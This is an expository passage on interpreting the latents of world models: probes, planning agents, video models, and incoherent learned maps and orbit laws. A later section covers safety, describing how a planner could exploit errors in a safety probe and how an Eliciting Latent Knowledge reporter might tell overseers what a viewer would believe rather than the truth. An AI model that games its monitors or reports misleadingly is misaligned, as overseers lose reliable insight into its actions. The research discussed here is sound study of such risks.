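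A linear probe can also succeed on a network that hasn't learned anything. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) converted each pair of numbers into 256 random wave-like features and fed these into a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the original pair almost perfectly. This works because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

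Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the probe in reverse, predicting the network's features from the known factors. If a representation has ten independent numbers with equal variance, and one of them is the ball's column, a probe can recover the column perfectly even though the column explains only a tenth of the representation's variance. In their simulation, the factors explained about 20 percent of the variance in wide random networks. In trained networks with 1,024 units, they explained 78 percent, or 99 percent when training also penalized large weights. The ordinary probe gave perfect scores in both trained cases.

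This score distinguishes a representation organized around the factors from one that only contains them. It doesn't show whether the factors affect the model's behavior, because a model may depend heavily on a signal with little variance. The score can also be low when the network encodes a factor accurately but along a curve.

Even a model whose latents contain the right information may predict badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a latent world model faithful if its latents preserve the full state and

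f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),

where r converts a state into latents, f is the true dynamics and f̂ is the learned dynamics. Predicting the next latents should give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. They measured how much of the variance in the encoded latents the model's predictions explained after a given number of steps.

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and *LeWorldModel* were tested on three simple control tasks, including one in which the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. The table gives results for two models that received single images and, during training, the true velocities. The probe's error is shown as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers.

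| Model | Probe's velocity error | Agreement after 10 steps | Agreement after 30 steps | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| *LeWorldModel* | 1.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Probes could read the velocities from both models. After 30 steps, TD-MPC2's predictions had little relation to what actually happened, yet it earned nearly as much reward as a version given the exact state, which scored 878. *LeWorldModel* predicted much better but failed the task. TD-MPC2 also has policy and value networks, which may compensate for poor predictions. *LeWorldModel* has to plan the movement with its predictions, and swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

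Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples and don't claim that all latent world models fail this way. But the tasks were simple, so neither a high reward nor an accurate probe is enough to show that a model's predictions are faithful.

A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is absent, as *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) points out for language models. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white disks failed even though the model kept track of the board.

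### Plans in Sokoban, chess and MuZero

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that had no explicit world model. The agent played Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid, where it had to push four boxes onto four targets. They first guessed two concepts the agent might use for each square: the direction from which it would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They labeled each square by recording what the agent later did.

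Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the agent's activations than from the raw board. This comparison is needed because a powerful enough probe could work out a plan from the board by itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

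To test for control, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector w for a desired answer to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w.

They built levels with a short and a long route, and used these vectors to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent toward the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| What takes the long route | Layer changed | Vectors from probes | Random vectors |
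|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | First | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent | Third | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box | First | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box | Third | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely, but the third-layer interventions did much better. In this agent, a direction corresponds to a concept with a clear name, a probe can detect it, and changing it usually has the expected effect. The researchers found these directions because they guessed the right concepts, which would be harder outside a grid game.

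Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for concepts that people might not already have in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied how MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero plays chess. In selected positions, they compared AlphaZero's latents z⁺ along its preferred line of play with its latents z⁻ along weaker lines. They then looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that

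v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for the pairs they compared. They kept concepts that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be new compared with human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time. People can therefore apparently learn from a latent concept without having a ready name for it, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

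AlphaZero searches over real board positions, so a person can follow its planned moves on a board, but MuZero plans with predicted latent states that don't have to correspond to a possible position. Hung Guei and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that turns these latents back into observations (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). The predictions became less accurate the further ahead the model looked, and the latents were better in the board games than in the Atari games. But training with the decoder changes what the latents contain, so the decoded images don't show what an ordinary MuZero agent represents.

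### Looking inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph and colleagues trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, a network that learns by filling in hidden pixels. Some of the probes kept the image patches separate, because averaging over them can hide where and when something happens. According to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), Joseph's team found that VideoMAE represents the direction of motion with a population code, in which each unit responds to a range of directions and only the units' combined activity indicates the exact one. Someone examining one unit at a time could therefore easily miss the code.

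Information about physics also becomes easier to read deeper in the networks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on MVP, a test that uses pairs of videos, probes on V-JEPA 2 scored 51.56 percent a quarter of the way through the network and 86.31 percent at the final layer. On IntPhys2, a test of intuitive physics, the average score rose from 16 percent at one quarter of the depth to 54.24 percent at three quarters. The probes measure where information is accessible, but not whether the model uses it to predict what happens next.

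The steering paper goes beyond reading physical concepts and changes them by altering VideoMAE's activations while it runs. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to video. Results from language models suggest that the features these autoencoders find may not work well as controls. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features could reliably steer what the model wrote.

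Latent actions can also include changes that the agent did not cause. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a latent action predicts effects the agent can control, and whether it keeps its meaning when the camera and background change.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Another way to test a model is to check whether its answers are consistent with one world, without examining its latents. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi rides in Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and directions such as "east, north". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

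The usual test is whether the model's next turn is legal, but this can be far too easy. Suppose a version of Connect Four has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and play continues until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of board states because a column is seldom full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. The distinction test took routes that lead to different situations, and checked whether the model identified continuations that were possible in only one of them. They also tested how the models handled detours by replacing some of the turns the models chose with random legal ones. The table shows the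 results, in percent, for models trained on three kinds of routes.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The first model gave valid directions 99 percent of the time without detours, but 69 percent of the time with detours at 1 percent of turns. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the model's latents, but the model often treated two routes to that intersection as though they led to different places.

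The researchers also drew maps from the directions the models produced. The random-walk model's map contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

However, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when detours made half of its turns random, so a map that is incoherent by these measures doesn't always lead to failure. The results also suggest that the training data caused much of the problem, because shortest paths rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on the stricter tests and with detours, while one trained on championship games did poorly on both.

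### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns when it has to apply its knowledge to a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions.

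They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time, so the search itself was not to blame.

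They also used a simpler world, almost identical to the ball's row on our screen. An agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays, and the model receives only the list of moves. A transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both predicted legal moves perfectly. The researchers then trained each model further on small datasets that gave random labels to the positions. A model that tracks position should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 on this test and the LSTM scored 0.78. On giving different answers for lists that end in different places, the transformer scored 0.68 and the LSTM scored 0.92.

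In Othello, the models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. A model trained to output the full board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Grouping boards this way is a reasonable simplification for predicting legal moves, but the result doesn't match the board that a player sees.

The test measures what a model learns easily from a little new data, so a poor result doesn't prove that the model's latents lack the information. The failure to learn gravity may also be specific to this model's design. It predicted each coordinate as a choice among 7,000 bins, and its training error treated a near miss the same as a distant one. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a direct reply,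 examines why the transformer failed, focusing on its inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its design favors. These points don't contradict the main finding that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law behind them.

### Checking a plan against a world model

Suppose we want a household robot to reject any plan that would break a vase. If its world model has a variable for whether the vase is intact, a program can check that variable at every step of the plan. If the model has only unnamed latent variables, we could train a probe to detect a broken vase, but the planner may find plans for which the probe is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers exploited errors in a learned model in a similar way.

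*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, analyzes this kind of problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predictor's latents might contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video looks normal.

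We could train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's latents. People would supply the correct answers in cases they can judge. A reporter that translates the latents truthfully would fit these answers, but so would one that infers what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video is misleading, which is when we most need a truthful answer.

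Ontology identification is the problem of finding how a model's variables correspond to the things people care about. The predictor may have no variable for "diamond" and instead describe the vault in terms of particles, or in categories nobody has thought of. The translation takes one line of arithmetic for the gap-and-midpoint model, but nobody knows how complicated it would be for a model of a whole building, or whether every question would have a clear answer.

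The mismatch may be small in practice. ARC deliberately looks for worst cases, so its examples show how a training method could fail, but not how often it would. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that many learners will arrive at similar abstractions because the world favors them. Othello-GPT is some evidence for this, since its categories were easy to translate once Nanda and colleagues had found them, but the orbit model is evidence against relying on such agreement.

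*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal safety argument with three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. A proof that a latent variable will stay below 2 would not show that the system is safe unless we knew what the variable represented. The paper therefore recommends world models that human experts can examine over black-box simulators.

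The proof is also only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out a way for the vase to break, a plan can be correctly proved safe and still break it. This objection is strongest for systems that act in homes or cities, where nobody can list everything that matters, and weaker for a machine that has a narrow job and physics that engineers already understand well.

### Building in readable variables

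Designers can require some latents to have known meanings from the start. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then uses only those concepts to produce its answer. To identify a bird, for example, it first predicts features such as wing color. A person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the answer changes.

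Concept bottleneck models need training data labeled with concepts. Koh and colleagues used a bird dataset with labels for more than a hundred features. Their models were a few percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network at identifying birds, but about as accurate at grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

Missing concepts would cause more trouble in a world model. If the only concepts are the columns of the ball and leaf, the model can't predict the ball's next move when it depends on the ball's speed. We could add unlabeled latents to carry the missing information, but the model might then use those and ignore the labeled ones. Later research also found that extra information can leak through the concepts themselves. A concept's predicted probability might be 0.71 or 0.74 depending on something unrelated to the concept, and the rest of the network can learn to use the difference.

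Language can reduce the work of labeling. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used a language model to suggest concepts and a network trained on images and captions to detect them, so nobody had to label each image. But captions describe what people find worth mentioning, which may not include a robot's exact grip or the friction of a table. Training on captions doesn't guarantee a simple representation either. Kutluozen and colleagues studied six pretrained vision models, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. They conclude that pretraining gives the models more structure than a random network has, but they still fall well short of representations organized mainly around the known factors.

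Another approach is to design the model so that its latents follow the real dynamics. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) trains a world model on observations and actions without rewards. The paper reports accurate predictions over long periods with at most a tenth as many parameters as DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or *LeWorldModel*. A smaller, more faithful model should be easier to study, but the method still needs recorded actions, and a person would still have to work out what the latents mean.
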